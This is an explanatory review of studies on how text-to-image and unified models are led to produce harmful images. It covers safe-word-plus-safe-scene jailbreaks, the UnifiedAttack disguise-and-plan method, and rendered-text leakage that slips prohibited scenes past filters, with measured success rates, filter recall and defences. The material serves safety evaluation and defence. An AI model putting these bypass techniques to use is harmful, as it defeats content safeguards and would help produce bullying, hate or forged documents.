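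These rates cover hateful symbols and scenes as well as slogans, so they don't show how often the systems catch rendered text alone. The generators were also older open-weight models that often spell badly. Pictures that people rated as only mildly harmful counted too, which probably lowers the recall. But some of the hateful pictures that all three systems missed contained explicit wording. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that misspellings, distorted letters and awkward angles may cause moderation systems to miss part of the meaning. Kumar and colleagues found the same weakness in OCR filters.

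Whether a developer can fix low recall by lowering the threshold depends on how well the scores separate harmful pictures from harmless ones. The usual measure of this is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For self-harm, OpenAI's service caught only 15% of cases but had an AUC of 0.95, so a lower threshold would catch many more without raising too many false alarms. For hate speech, its AUC was 0.49 and Rekognition's was 0.53, so no threshold would reliably separate harmful pictures from harmless ones.

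## Can harmless words and a harmless scene add up to a harmful image?

Yes, a caption can turn an ordinary picture into an insult or a false claim, even if nobody would object to either one alone. In a 2024 test of nine image generators, 7% to 69% of the pictures were harmful in this way, depending on the generator, and most filters did little better than letting everything through. Words that a user supplies only as lettering can also change what the generator draws around them, an effect that researchers reported in October 2026 in all six generators they measured.

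### How a caption changes a picture

The sentence "Smells wonderful, doesn't it?" could advertise perfume under a picture of a rose, but under a photo of a classmate it is bullying. The photo alone is an ordinary school portrait, so the harm comes from combining it with the sentence.

*Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Some memes are hateful because of the text or the picture alone, and fixing them requires replacing that part. Others are hateful only because of the combination, so replacing either part removes the hateful message.

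*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* gives a formal condition for pairs of objects in a scene, which also works for words and scenes. Let *F* be an ideal safety judgement that equals 1 for safe content and 0 for unsafe content. For words *w* and a scene *s*, the problem cases are those where

*F*(*w*) = 1, *F*(*s*) = 1 and *F*(*w* ⊕ *s*) = 0

Here *w* ⊕ *s* is the finished picture, with the words in the scene.

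Suppose a company runs an OCR filter on the words and a scene filter on the picture, and blocks the image if either filter flags it. Both filters can work perfectly and still pass the classmate poster. Making them stricter doesn't help much, because to catch the poster the company would have to block the sentence everywhere, including in perfume adverts, or block every school portrait. To distinguish the poster from the advert, a check has to evaluate the words and the scene together.

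Sometimes even considering the words and the scene together isn't enough to tell whether an image is harmful. A photo of a flooded street with today's date on it is misleading if the flood happened ten years ago, but nothing in the image shows that the date is wrong.

### The first systematic test

In *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested nine generators with 1,400 prompts of this kind. A different team, whose first author is also named Liu, ran the 2022 spelling test. The paper on jailbreaks came out in September 2024 and appeared at ACL, a major conference on language technology, in July 2025.

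Each prompt described a scene and supplied a few words for a sign, so the test was about copying text. GPT-4 wrote candidate prompts on 26 subjects from OpenAI's usage policy. The team removed prompts in which the scene or the words were unsafe on their own, then kept the strongest 10% for each subject. That left 500 prompts on hate speech, 400 on physical harm, 300 on fraud and 200 on pornography. The screening was imperfect because some of the physical-harm scenes contain weapons, and a strict provider might reject those regardless of the words on the sign.

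GPT-4o judged the pictures and was instructed to mark one as unsafe only if the words and the scene were each harmless alone but had a harmful meaning together. Pictures without clear text counted as safe. The table also shows each generator's spelling accuracy, with credit for partly correct text.

| Generator | Unsafe pictures | Spelling accuracy, partial matches |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 7.4% | 3.3% |
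| DALL·E 2 | 25.1% | 4.9% |
| GlyphControl | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 38.2% | 16.4% |
| SDXL | 44.4% | 18.5% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 59.1% | 37.0% |
| Proteus | 62.9% | 31.4% |
| DALL·E 3 | 68.2% | 50.4% |
| OpenDalle | 69.1% | 48.4% |

The rates for the two DALL·E models cover only the images that passed OpenAI's checks. For DALL·E 3, 76.9% passed, so about 52% of all prompts (0.769 × 0.682) gave the user an unsafe image.

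### Better spelling, more harm

The generators that spelled best also produced the most unsafe pictures. Across the nine generators, the correlation between spelling accuracy and the rate of unsafe pictures is about 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Safe Latent Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion with added protection against inappropriate content, had by far the lowest unsafe rate, at 7.4%. But it could barely write, so the low rate is little evidence that the protection works on combinations of harmless words and scenes.

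Part of this link comes from the scoring, because a picture with no clear text counted as safe. Generators that spell well may also follow the rest of the prompt better. Results from a single generator partly avoid the second problem, and Liu and colleagues give them for DALL·E 3:

| Unsafe pictures, by how much of the text OCR matched | Hate speech | Physical harm | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the text | 73.9% | 96.7% | 76.5% |
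| None of the text | 43.2% | 81.0% | 55.2% |
| Average for all pictures | 63.3% | 85.4% | 72.4% |

The share of unsafe pictures rises with spelling accuracy in all three categories, but it is already high even when OCR finds no match. People can often understand a misspelled sign, and GPT-4o had instructions to ignore minor mistakes. The 81% for physical harm may also reflect scenes that were objectionable from the start.

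### A weak judge

The main weakness of the study is its judge, GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues labelled 482 pictures by hand, half of them safe and half unsafe, and GPT-4o's verdicts matched 74.3% of the labels. Guessing would have matched about 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they also tried as a judge, matched only 53.9%.

One simple adjustment can't correct the results. GPT-4o's labels matched people's on 75.7% of the safe pictures, so it apparently labeled about 24% of them unsafe. If it had done that for every generator, none could have scored below about 24%, yet Safe Latent Diffusion scored 7.4%, so the error rate must vary between generators. The study is good evidence of a large difference between generators that can render text and those that can't, but it doesn't show whether DALL·E 3 was safer than OpenDalle.

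### Filters that check one part at a time

To test prompt filters, Liu and colleagues made four harmless variants of each harmful prompt by removing or replacing either the scene or the words. Of the resulting 7,000 prompts, 1,400 were harmful, so a filter that let everything through would be right 80% of the time.

None of the filters clearly beat that. Lists of banned words from two image services scored 79% to 80%, depending on the category. OpenAI's moderation service scored 77% to 80%, and GPT-3.5 scored 73% to 77%. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, scored at most 71% when given worked examples.

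But accuracy can make a useful filter look useless here. A filter that caught 80% of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 20% of the harmless ones would also be right 80% of the time. Recall figures for one filter, which compared the meaning of each prompt with OpenAI's prohibited uses, show that it did miss almost all the harmful prompts. It caught 4.9% of those on hate speech and 0.6% of those on physical harm.

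Filters for finished pictures did only slightly better. Q16, the general detector that Xie and colleagues later tested on pages of text, scored 61% to 65%. Depending on the category, that was 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points better than passing every picture or blocking every picture, whichever scored higher. Q16's scores are less bad than they sound, because the correct answers in this test came from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o matches human judgments about 74% of the time, even a filter that always matched them would score only about 74%.

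Live services also caught few of the requests. The team sent 44 of the hate-speech prompts to each of three image services. Midjourney rejected none, Gen-2 rejected 4.5%, and Leonardo.AI rejected 11.4%. Of the images returned, 24% to 40% were unsafe. These results are from 2024, and the services have since changed. None of the filters in the study was a modern vision-language model that could process the sign's text and the scene together.

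### Newer generators

Liu and colleagues later tested two newer open-weight models. Stable Diffusion 3 produced unsafe images for 57.0% of the prompts, and FLUX.1-dev did so for 47.4%. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones because OpenAI had updated GPT-4o by then, but they can probably be compared with each other. FLUX.1-dev produced fewer unsafe images even though it spelled better, scoring 63.5% for partly correct spelling against 59.0% for Stable Diffusion 3. Once most signs are readable, other differences between generators may matter more than spelling.

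Two image-editing models produced unsafe pictures for only 1.8% and 3.4% of the hate-speech prompts because they could barely add readable text to a picture. Current editing tools can do this, so that protection is probably gone.

*All Changes May Have Invariant Principles* (January 2026) reports a small test on Qwen-Image, which spells much better. Some kinds of request for harmful memes succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and a guard that checked for harmful steps in a meme's design cut success rates by more than half. The test shows that a current open-weight generator can make such images, but it used only 10 to 12 target memes, too few to give a reliable rate.

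Harmless objects can also combine into a harmful image without any writing. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* tested 13 generators with about 20,000 prompts, using 51 pairs such as a child and an arcade, which together can suggest underage gambling. FLUX.1 avoided the harmful meaning only 1.57% of the time. Weaker generators looked safer partly because they failed to draw both objects, much as Safe Latent Diffusion looked safer because it couldn't write.

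The harm can also be spread over several pictures. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) deals with picture stories that convey hateful intent through innocent-looking panels. A filter that checks each panel separately can miss that intent, just as one that checks only the words can miss the harm in a single image.

### Text and images produced together

A chat assistant can also write an answer and draw a picture to go with it. In *UnifiedAttack* (October 2026), Luo, Guo and colleagues tested this with 495 harmful requests. They took 403 from an existing benchmark, keeping those for which a language model predicted that a picture would make the answer more harmful. They wrote the other 92, which were requests for fake evidence such as forged documents and medical records.

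The attack disguised the requests and made the model plan its answer before writing it. GPT-4o-mini scored the text and picture together from 0 to 10, and a score of 4 or more counted as a success.

| Model | Plain requests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 24% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 89% |
| BAGEL (open-weight) | 44% | 80% |

Plain requests for fake evidence succeeded 40% to 61% of the time, compared with about 6% to 14% for hate speech. Forgery may therefore be a weak spot even without an attack.

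It is hard to tell from these rates how much the combination matters. Luo and colleagues define the danger as text and images that do much more harm together than separately, but they report no scores for either the text or the image alone. Harmful written instructions with an unnecessary image could therefore count as a success. They also report no human check of GPT-4o-mini's scores, and all five models are old as of October 2026.

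The study covers little rendered text. The team discarded tasks that needed densely labeled pictures, reasoning that generators couldn't draw them reliably. That may have been reasonable for the models they tested, but developers of newer generators advertise this ability.

### When the lettering changes the scene

If a user asks for a bus station with a sign that mentions a brown leather suitcase, the suitcase should appear only in the sign's text, but the generator may also draw one in the station. Li and colleagues call this *rendered-text semantic leakage*, and it can happen because the scene and the lettering share one prompt.

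Leakage is tricky to measure. A vision-language model that looks for a suitcase might say yes because it has read the word on the sign. Li and colleagues therefore hid the writing before they asked:

1. OCR software finds the text in the picture.
2. A program blurs those areas. If OCR can still read the text, the program covers it with a patch of average colour.
3. A vision-language model answers two questions about the masked picture. One asks whether the object or effect is present, and the other asks for visual evidence apart from any writing.
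4. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1. If the average is above 0.5, the picture counts as leakage.

The suitcase might also appear because suitcases are common in bus stations. To check for this, the team generated pictures from the same scene descriptions with other words on the sign, including a made-up word. They compared how closely each masked picture matched the original words, using CLIP. Let *r* be the words, *x* the masked picture made with them, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ the masked pictures made with other words. The normalised score is

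sim(*r*, *x*) − ½ [sim(*r*, *x*₁) + sim(*r*, *x*₂)]

where sim is CLIP's similarity score. A positive result means that the scene moved towards the meaning of the words. The average was positive for all six generators, at 0.05 to 0.08.

### How often the words leak

The main test had 60 harmless goals. Half were local, such as adding a dog, and half affected the whole picture, such as changing the lighting. The team tried each goal six times, combining three wordings of the sign with two background scenes, one of which suited the goal better.

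| Generator | Requested words that OCR found | Goals that leaked at least once in six pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 74% | 71.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 74% | 78.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 57% | 91.7% |
| FLUX-2-dev | 56% | 95.0% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 92% | 98.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 94% | 98.3% |

The last column gives the success rate over six tries, which is higher than the rate for a single picture. If each picture independently had a 19% chance of leaking, about 72% of goals would leak at least once in six pictures (1 − 0.81⁶).

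Leakage might occur when generators fail to spell an object's name and draw the object instead. This could explain some leakage in the four open-weight models. In their clearest cases of leakage, they spelled the key word correctly only 24% of the time, and otherwise misspelled or omitted it. But GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 spelled the key word correctly in 92% of such cases and still drew the object, so better spelling won't necessarily stop leakage.

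Two authors checked the automatic scoring by rating all 1,440 pictures from the open-weight models. A picture counted as leakage if one of them saw a significant effect and the other saw at least a partial one. Against these ratings, the automatic score had a precision of 97.41% and a recall of 82.06%, so it missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. They didn't check the scoring this way for the two commercial generators, which had the highest leakage rates.

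### From harmless goals to harmful ones

Leakage can help people get prohibited scenes past safeguards, because the part of the request that describes the scene looks harmless.

Li and colleagues tested this with 120 requests on the four open-weight models. GPT-5.4 first rewrote each request, as some image products do to improve the prompt. After rewriting, 52.5% of the pictures were unsafe, compared with an average of 34.5% for ordinary harmful requests from five other sets. Without rewriting, the rate for the 120 requests was 74.2%. The paper includes examples from commercial systems but no success rates for them.

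Two automatic checks classified the images as safe or unsafe. They agreed with two human annotators on 81.6% and 79.1% of a sample of 560 images, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (78.6%). One annotator called 38% of the sample harmful and the other 53%, so the exact percentages depend a good deal on who is judging.

Rewriting requests works poorly here because the rewriter has to keep the words for the sign. Those words can still be flagged, though, and two text classifiers together flagged 98.3% of the requests before rewriting and 87.5% afterwards. Blocking every flagged request would therefore stop most of them, but it might also stop an anti-bullying poster that quotes an insult. If the image shows a harmful scene, a scene filter may detect it. Neither kind of filter has anything harmful to detect in the classmate poster, because the words and the scene are each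 harmless.

Li and colleagues also tried to stop the leakage inside FLUX-2-dev, which forms the general scene before the letters become readable. In their tests, the scene matched the meaning of the words most closely at step 20 of the drawing process, while the spelling kept improving until about step 30. For the first 20 steps, they hid the parts of the encoded prompt that carried the meaning of the words, then restored them so that the model could finish the lettering.

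This reduced leakage on the 120 harmful requests from 97.5% to 65.0%. On two sets of harmless requests, the share of words that OCR could find fell from 98.5% to 95.0% and from 93.7% to 86.7%, with the larger loss on pictures that contained several pieces of text. The method needs access to the model's internals, and the team tested it on only one model. Telling a different rewriting model to ignore the meaning of the lettering lowered the share of unsafe pictures only from 80.4% to 72.5%.

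The team reported the problem to OpenAI and Google on 24 August 2026 and had received no substantive response from either by 15 September.

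## Are the instructions and diagrams accurate enough to use?

In tests from 2026, the best image generators copied whole pages of text with few errors, but diagrams were much less reliable. In one large study, human raters judged only about 64% of the required connections correct. Most of this evidence comes from harmless pictures, because attack studies mainly measure whether a harmful page looks usable.

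### Four properties that can fail separately

Suppose someone asks for a poster on how to descale a coffee machine, with a labelled diagram of the machine. The poster can go wrong in four ways:

- **Legibility:** the letters are too smudged or malformed to read.
- **Copying:** the letters are clear, but the generator has changed text that the user supplied, such as turning 30 minutes into 80.
- **Content:** the generator has made up a wrong instruction and drawn it perfectly.
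- **Spatial relations:** the labels have the right words, but the line from "water tank" ends at the drip tray.

A threatening note only has to be legible and match the requested text. Technical instructions must also be correct, and in a parts diagram each label must point to the right part.

Sharp lettering is a poor guide to whether the text matches the request. *UltraText Bench* (October 2026), a benchmark, scores the two separately. Z-Image-Turbo, the fast version of an open-weight generator, produced slightly clearer pages than the standard version but made more mistakes. It scored 74 out of 100 for clarity and 41 for fidelity to the request, while the standard version scored 71 and 56.

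### Copying a page of text

*X-Omni* (2025) introduced LongText-Bench, a common test of long text, in July 2025. Even its longer English passages mostly have only 30 to 50 words. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS-Image Technical Report*, found that published scores for strong generators now fall between 96% and 99%, so the test does little to distinguish them.

Xu and colleagues therefore built a harder test, LongLongTextBench, from 240 literary passages in English and Chinese, each 444 to 2,863 characters long. OCR software reads each picture, and the score is the share of requested English words or Chinese characters it finds.

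*UltraText Bench* covers more practical documents, including menus, invoices, forms and newspapers. Each of its 432 prompts gives the exact wording for 4 to 12 areas of the picture. A vision-language model checks the picture against a list of everything it should contain. Fidelity makes up 60% of the score and clarity 30%. The hardest English prompts average about 2,400 characters.

| Generator | UltraText Bench, overall | UltraText Bench, hardest English pages | LongLongTextBench |
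|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 97.0 | 96.8 | – |
| Nano Banana Pro | – | – | 96.6% |
| MOSS-Image (open-weight) | – | – | 96.3% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 91.5 | 75.4 | 55.3% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 (open-weight) | 68.0 | 42.9 | 64.9% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 58.0 | 77.2 | – |

GPT Image 2 came first in both tests, even though *UltraText Bench* ran it at its low quality setting. GPT Image 1.5, OpenAI's previous generator, scored 77 on the hardest English pages but only 18 on the hardest Chinese ones. Some strong commercial generators still reproduce long text poorly. Seedream 5.0 Pro reproduced 93% of the words in the shortest group of English passages on LongLongTextBench, but 42% in the longest group. The tests don't include ChatGPT Images 2.5, ChatGPT Images 2.6 or Nano Banana 2.1.

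GPT Image 2 reproduced 97.3% of the words in the longest English passages. At that rate, a 300-word page would have about eight missing or wrong words, although OCR mistakes probably account for some of them. The remaining errors can matter because a reader can usually guess a garbled "the", but not a garbled quantity or temperature.

LongLongTextBench also doesn't score word order. "Add the flour before the eggs" and "add the eggs before the flour" contain the same words, so an image with either sentence would get full marks. This matters little when testing whether a generator can draw a page of prose, but instructions with steps in the wrong order may be useless.

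The scores in *UltraText Bench* have a different weakness because the judge sometimes misses errors. It gave top marks to a picture of computer code with degraded small characters, but it also gave zero for accuracy to a picture that showed some of the requested chat text. Vision-language models can also miss a misspelling by correcting it as they read. Ten people helped check the scores, but *UltraText Bench* gives no figures for how well they agreed with the judge. Nano Banana 2's score of 97 may be too high, since Google admits that even version 2.1 struggles with small characters and long paragraphs.

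### Labelled diagrams

Diagrams are harder because the generator has to put the right words in the right places and connect them correctly. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (June 2026) tests this with 1,300 figures from scientific journals. Experts wrote a prompt for each figure, describing it as an ordinary user might. A judge model then checked each generated picture for the objects, labels, relations and layout described in the prompt.

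For a label, let *E* be 1 if the wording is exactly right, *R* be 1 if it is readable, and *A* be 1 if it is attached to the right thing. Each is otherwise 0. The label's score is

*E* × (½*R* + ½*A*)

A label with the wrong wording scores zero, and a readable label with the right wording scores half if it is on the wrong object. If an arrow or other relation appears in the picture, it gets half its credit for being the right type and half for pointing in the right direction.

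| What the prompt required | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 89% | 87% |
| Objects | 81% | 77% |
| Relations | 57% | 54% |
| Labels | 39% | 33% |

GPT Image 2 scores 99 for copying a page and 39% for labels, but the tasks differ. *UltraText Bench* gives the generator every string to copy, while the label prompts leave it more freedom. A generator that writes "sunlight" where the original figure has "solar radiation" presumably gets no credit, although the diagram may be fine. The 39% is therefore not the probability that a label is correct.

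The benchmark also counts text that appears in neither the prompt nor the original figure. Such additions made up 52% of the text GPT Image 2 drew. Some may be true, because no figure includes everything true about its subject, but a reader who doesn't know the subject can't tell which ones to trust.

Three experts rated 1,080 of the pictures by the same rules. Their scores had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 with those of GPT-5.4, one of the two judge models. This is good evidence that one generator does better than another, but weaker evidence for the exact percentages.

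Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Sivia*, used human raters for a larger study of one type of diagram, the overview figure that shows how a method in a research paper works. They generated 1,964 of these for 445 papers. For each paper, they had listed 5 to 14 connections that the figure had to show, such as which component passes its results to which. The raters' 17,973 judgements were:

- 64% correct
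- 23% missing
- 13% ambiguous or wrong

Someone following a diagram may notice a wrong arrow but is less likely to notice a missing step, because the diagram still looks complete.

Other benchmarks find similar errors. *Math-Vision Diagrams* (2026) reports that label errors were the most common failure in mathematical diagrams. Models added labels that weren't in the original, left out ones that were, or put them in the wrong place. *SciDiagramEdit* (2026) found that when GPT-Image-2 edited diagrams, the elements looked polished, but labels, superscripts and numbers in tables tended to change. Changing one superscript can turn 10³ into 10², a tenfold error.

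*SciFlow-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest scores. Its software converts each generated diagram into a list of components and arrows, then compares that list with one for the original figure. Missing, reversed and unsupported arrows lower the score. Nano Banana Pro scored highest, at 0.116 out of 1.

That doesn't mean 88% of the diagram was wrong. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o write code for the diagrams and rendered it with ordinary drawing software. The software draws exactly the arrows in the code, yet these diagrams scored only 0.091, so either the matching must be very strict or the descriptions must allow many reasonable diagrams. The benchmark is more useful for showing that a diagram's appearance is a poor guide to its structure. SDXL, an older generator, scored 0.271 for its images but only 0.013 for their structure.

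### How small errors add up

A diagram can have mostly correct labels and still be wrong as a whole. Suppose a diagram of a flower has ten labels, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60%. With 20 labels, it falls to 36%.

Real errors aren't independent. If the generator swaps "stamen" and "pistil", it gets two labels wrong. If every error is part of a swap and no diagram has more than one swap, a 5% error rate in diagrams with ten labels each means that 25% of the diagrams contain a swap and the other 75% are entirely correct.

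Some diagrams are also harder than others. If half of all diagrams are so simple that every label is right, and each label in the other half has a 90% chance of being right, the average is still 95%. But the share of perfect diagrams is

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.67

or 67%. In the extreme case, where a diagram has either no errors or nothing but errors, 95% would be perfect. Errors that cluster in a few diagrams leave more of the others usable.

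Yuan and colleagues got their best result after improving their system with human feedback. It got 93.5% of the required connections right on 48 new papers, with ten connections checked in each figure. By the same calculation, about half of the figures would have all ten right if the errors were independent. At the system's initial accuracy of 78.2%, about 9% would. The true shares are probably higher because errors cluster.

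Accuracy also falls as diagrams get more complex. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* found that every generator met fewer of the prompt's requirements as the number of elements grew, though GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro declined the least. A 95% success rate on simple diagrams would therefore overstate accuracy on complex ones.

One mistake can ruin a diagram for a reader who doesn't know the subject. A botanist would notice the swapped labels on the flower and correct them, but a pupil using the picture to learn the parts would not. Novices who rely on generated instructions would likewise miss the mistakes in them.

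### Does planning or searching first help?

Planning helps when someone still has to work out what the picture should show. Yuan and colleagues compared figures made from a short brief with figures made from a brief plus a list of connections that a language model had extracted from the paper. The list raised accuracy by 4, 15 and 20 percentage points in three groups of papers. In the two groups with the larger gains, most of the improvement came from fewer omissions.

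Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit from a structured prompt that specified components and relations. Nano Banana Pro's structure score was 0.051 with a plain description of the method and 0.116 with the structured prompt.

In *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise*, however, rewriting prompts in a structured form hardly changed how well GPT Image 2 met the prompts' requirements (66.3% before and 66.6% after). The experts who wrote the original prompts had already decided what the figure should show, and the rewriting wasn't allowed to add anything. Some weaker generators benefited, including HunyuanImage-3.0, which rose from 36% to 46%.

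A plan can't prevent every error. In one case that Yuan and colleagues traced, the plan and the prompt both included a step, but one of the two pictures made from that prompt left it out. In another, the plan lacked a required connection, so the generator never received it.

The evidence on searching for material is weaker. When Yuan and colleagues gave the system a published figure from another paper as a reference, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points. A figure chosen for its similarity did no better than one chosen at random. Another paper's figure can suggest a layout but doesn't contain the facts the new figure needs. A web search that finds the right source text might help more.

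Xu and colleagues built a planning tool that looks up facts and reference pictures before it writes the prompt. They asked people to compare posters, infographics and app screens made from different kinds of prompt. The Elo ratings were:

| Prompt | Rating |
|---|---|
| Short request | 1,082 |
| Request expanded by a language model, without retrieving references | 1,541 |
| Plan from the full tool, written as prose | 1,506 |
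| Plan from the full tool, written as a structured layout | 1,623 |

The gap between the short and expanded requests means people would prefer the expanded version in about 93% of comparisons. But the tool's plan did no better than simple expansion when both were prose, so the results don't show that looking things up helped. The raters judged how complete, readable and well organised the designs were, which isn't the same as checking the facts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that factual errors by the language model can spoil the plan even if the generator draws it faithfully.

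The web search in ChatGPT Images 2.0's thinking mode should help with facts the model lacks, but the source may be wrong, and the image may still show correct facts incorrectly.

### Looking usable and being usable

The attack studies measured something different from these benchmarks. An AI judge, such as GPT-5 in Xie and colleagues' study, can rate how usable a page looks, but it can't confirm by reading the instructions that they work.

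A page on adjusting a bicycle brake might have a list of tools, six numbered steps and a tightening force for each bolt. It would look just as usable if one of the forces were ten times too high. GPT-5 might detect the mistake because bicycle repair is a common subject. It is less likely to detect one in an obscure procedure, where even a specialist might have to try the steps to be sure.

Chatbot researchers have dealt with a related problem. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, the 2024 paper that introduced the StrongREJECT request set, argues that many published jailbreak success rates are too high because they count vague or useless answers as successes. Its scoring method gives refusals a zero and rates other answers on how specific and convincing they are.

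This removes many empty answers, but an answer can be specific and convincing but still wrong. The StrongREJECT paper also found that the methods best at getting past a model's safety training tended to make its answers worse.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much jailbreaks reduce the accuracy of language models, using questions with known answers. The researchers made models refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. Accuracy fell by up to 92%, but the drop varied widely between jailbreak methods.

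It isn't clear how much of this applies to pictures. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that too much disguise can damage the meaning of the text or make it hard to read. A generator that composes instructions from a disguised request could plausibly lose accuracy as a chatbot can, and also make drawing errors. Text supplied by the user should be less affected, because the generator only has to copy it.

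Researchers could use harmless diagrams to measure how much bypassing a generator's refusals reduces accuracy. They could train an open-weight generator to refuse diagrams of the water cycle, bypass the refusal with existing attacks, and have teachers mark the results alongside diagrams from the original generator.

Expert review of hazardous pictures is better evidence than a judge's score for how useful they look. The bioweapons expert who reviewed pictures from Images 2.0 for OpenAI found that some could potentially help a novice, so errors don't make all such pictures useless. But the finding doesn't include a rate or cover other subjects.

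## Is harmful text in a picture more dangerous than the same text in chat?

It depends on what the text is for. A page of instructions is usually no more dangerous as a picture than as chat text, and it is often less convenient. Fake receipts, official notices and newspaper front pages are more dangerous as pictures because people trust these documents partly for how they look. The same words in a chat reply would fool hardly anyone. The best figures on real misuse are for expense receipts. By spring 2026, AI had become the most common way of making the fake receipts that one detection company caught.

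### Three views

Ying and colleagues treat harmful text in a picture as equivalent to the same text in chat. They say a picture of a classroom whiteboard with dangerous instructions on it "carries precisely the harm of the text it contains". Xie and colleagues argue that pictures may amplify the harm, because people can read them easily and share them widely.

In the appendix to *PAST2HARM*, Mukhopadhyay calls image output "a categorically different threat surface". On this view, harmful text is readable, searchable and attributable, while pictures spread immediately, affect people emotionally in ways that text doesn't, and are far more dangerous as disinformation. The example is a fake newspaper front page, with a masthead, bylines and a portrait, that makes a scandalous claim about a head of state. A written description of that page would do much less damage.

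The experiments in the three papers measure how often attacks succeed, not how far the pictures spread or how many people believe them, so these arguments remain untested there. The front page is a convincing example, but it gives little reason to think instructions are more dangerous in a picture, since a procedure works equally well when read in chat.

The point about attribution is doubtful too. Text pasted from a chatbot usually has no obvious sign of its origin, while OpenAI watermarks its pictures. Mukhopadhyay even notes that pictures from Nano Banana Pro have a visible identifying mark in the corner. Such marks only help if somebody looks for them, and they may not survive a crop or a screenshot.

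### What a chat reply does better

The first argument against these views is that text in a picture is less convenient to use than text in chat. A chat reply can run to thousands of words, while a picture holds about a page. The reader can also search the reply, copy a line from it or paste a command into another program. According to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*, the model accepts text but returns only images, so there is nothing to select and copy.

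Having to transcribe text from a picture matters most for computer code, where one misread character can stop a program from working. For other instructions it is a small nuisance, because free OCR software can recover most of the words from a clear page.

Chat also allows follow-up questions, so a novice who gets stuck on a step can ask what went wrong. Image tools allow something similar, since a user can request changes to a picture over several turns. But a chat assistant that refused to write the instructions will probably refuse to explain them too, so the user would have to get every clarification as another picture.

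Mukhopadhyay's results suggest this has limits. After a first success, the attack kept pushing the generator towards more severe content, and a judge model scored each result. The median severity peaked at about the sixth step and then fell. In one example, pictures made from a request for weapons instructions became repetitive and lost detail. In another, a campaign that mocked people for their weight turned into one about self-acceptance. The attack pushed for more extreme pictures rather than asking practical questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about follow-ups.

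### The cost of a thousand words

Text is also cheaper, though by less than one might expect. On 21 November 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, listed standard rates of $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol and $40 for the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra. A thousand English words take roughly 1,333 tokens.

GPT-Image-2.6 costs $30 per million image tokens. A worked example in OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, has 824 tokens in one picture, as of 2 December:

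824 × $30 / 1,000,000 = $0.02472

or about 2.5 cents. The cost per word depends on how much text the picture holds. The table assumes 300 words for a dense page and 50 for a poster.

| Output | Words per output | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol, chat text | Up to thousands | $0.013 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chat text | Up to thousands | $0.053 |
| GPT-Image-2.6, dense page | 300 | $0.082 |
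| GPT-Image-2.6, poster | 50 | $0.494 |

Words on a dense page cost about six times as much as text from Sol, but only about one and a half times as much as text from Astra. The gap with Astra could disappear, because AI companies generally charge for the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. If Astra used as many tokens for reasoning as for the answer, its text would cost $0.107 per thousand words.

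The price of a picture is just as uncertain. It depends on the size and quality the developer chooses. In OpenAI's image models before GPT-Image-2, a square picture used about 15 times as many tokens at high quality as at low quality. A developer who reaches the generator through a chat model also pays for the chat model's tokens.

In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* listed text output from Nano Banana Pro at $12 per million tokens and image output at $120. If a 300-word page takes 1,000 image tokens, a thousand words cost 40 cents as pictures, 25 times the 1.6 cents they cost as text.

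Chat is usually cheaper, but the difference is too small to matter to someone who wants a few pages. Ten pages generated as images would cost about 25 cents at OpenAI's example price, or about 60 cents at 2.4 attempts per page, the average in Xie and colleagues' attack. The difference might matter to a spammer who wants a million different messages.

### What a picture adds to instructions

Someone who wants harmful instructions usually has other places to look. A chat assistant may provide them, whether or not the request is disguised, and so may an unfiltered open-weight language model. Books, papers and websites also cover many dangerous subjects. A picture adds risk only if it gives the person something that the best of these alternatives doesn't, or makes it much easier to get.

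Attack success rates don't measure whether harmful text is more dangerous in a picture than in chat. The April and July studies count a picture of harmful instructions as a success even if the same instructions appear on the first page of a web search.

The clearest limit on the added risk is the availability of open-weight language models. Someone who can run a model that writes a set of instructions correctly gains almost nothing by getting the same text from a commercial image generator. People without the skill or hardware to run one may still find a commercial app easier.

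The modality gap matters most for knowledge that only the best commercial models have. OpenAI's guide shows GPT-6.2 Astra calling the image generator as a tool, so one of the company's strongest chat models can help make a picture. If OpenAI guarded Astra's written answers more strictly than its pictures, a picture could contain something that neither the chat assistant nor a model run at home would provide.

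OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5 suggest the danger is limited for now, since neither version reached the "High" threshold for biology or cybersecurity. It is unclear whether this would hold if a stronger chat model worked out the answer and passed it to the image generator.

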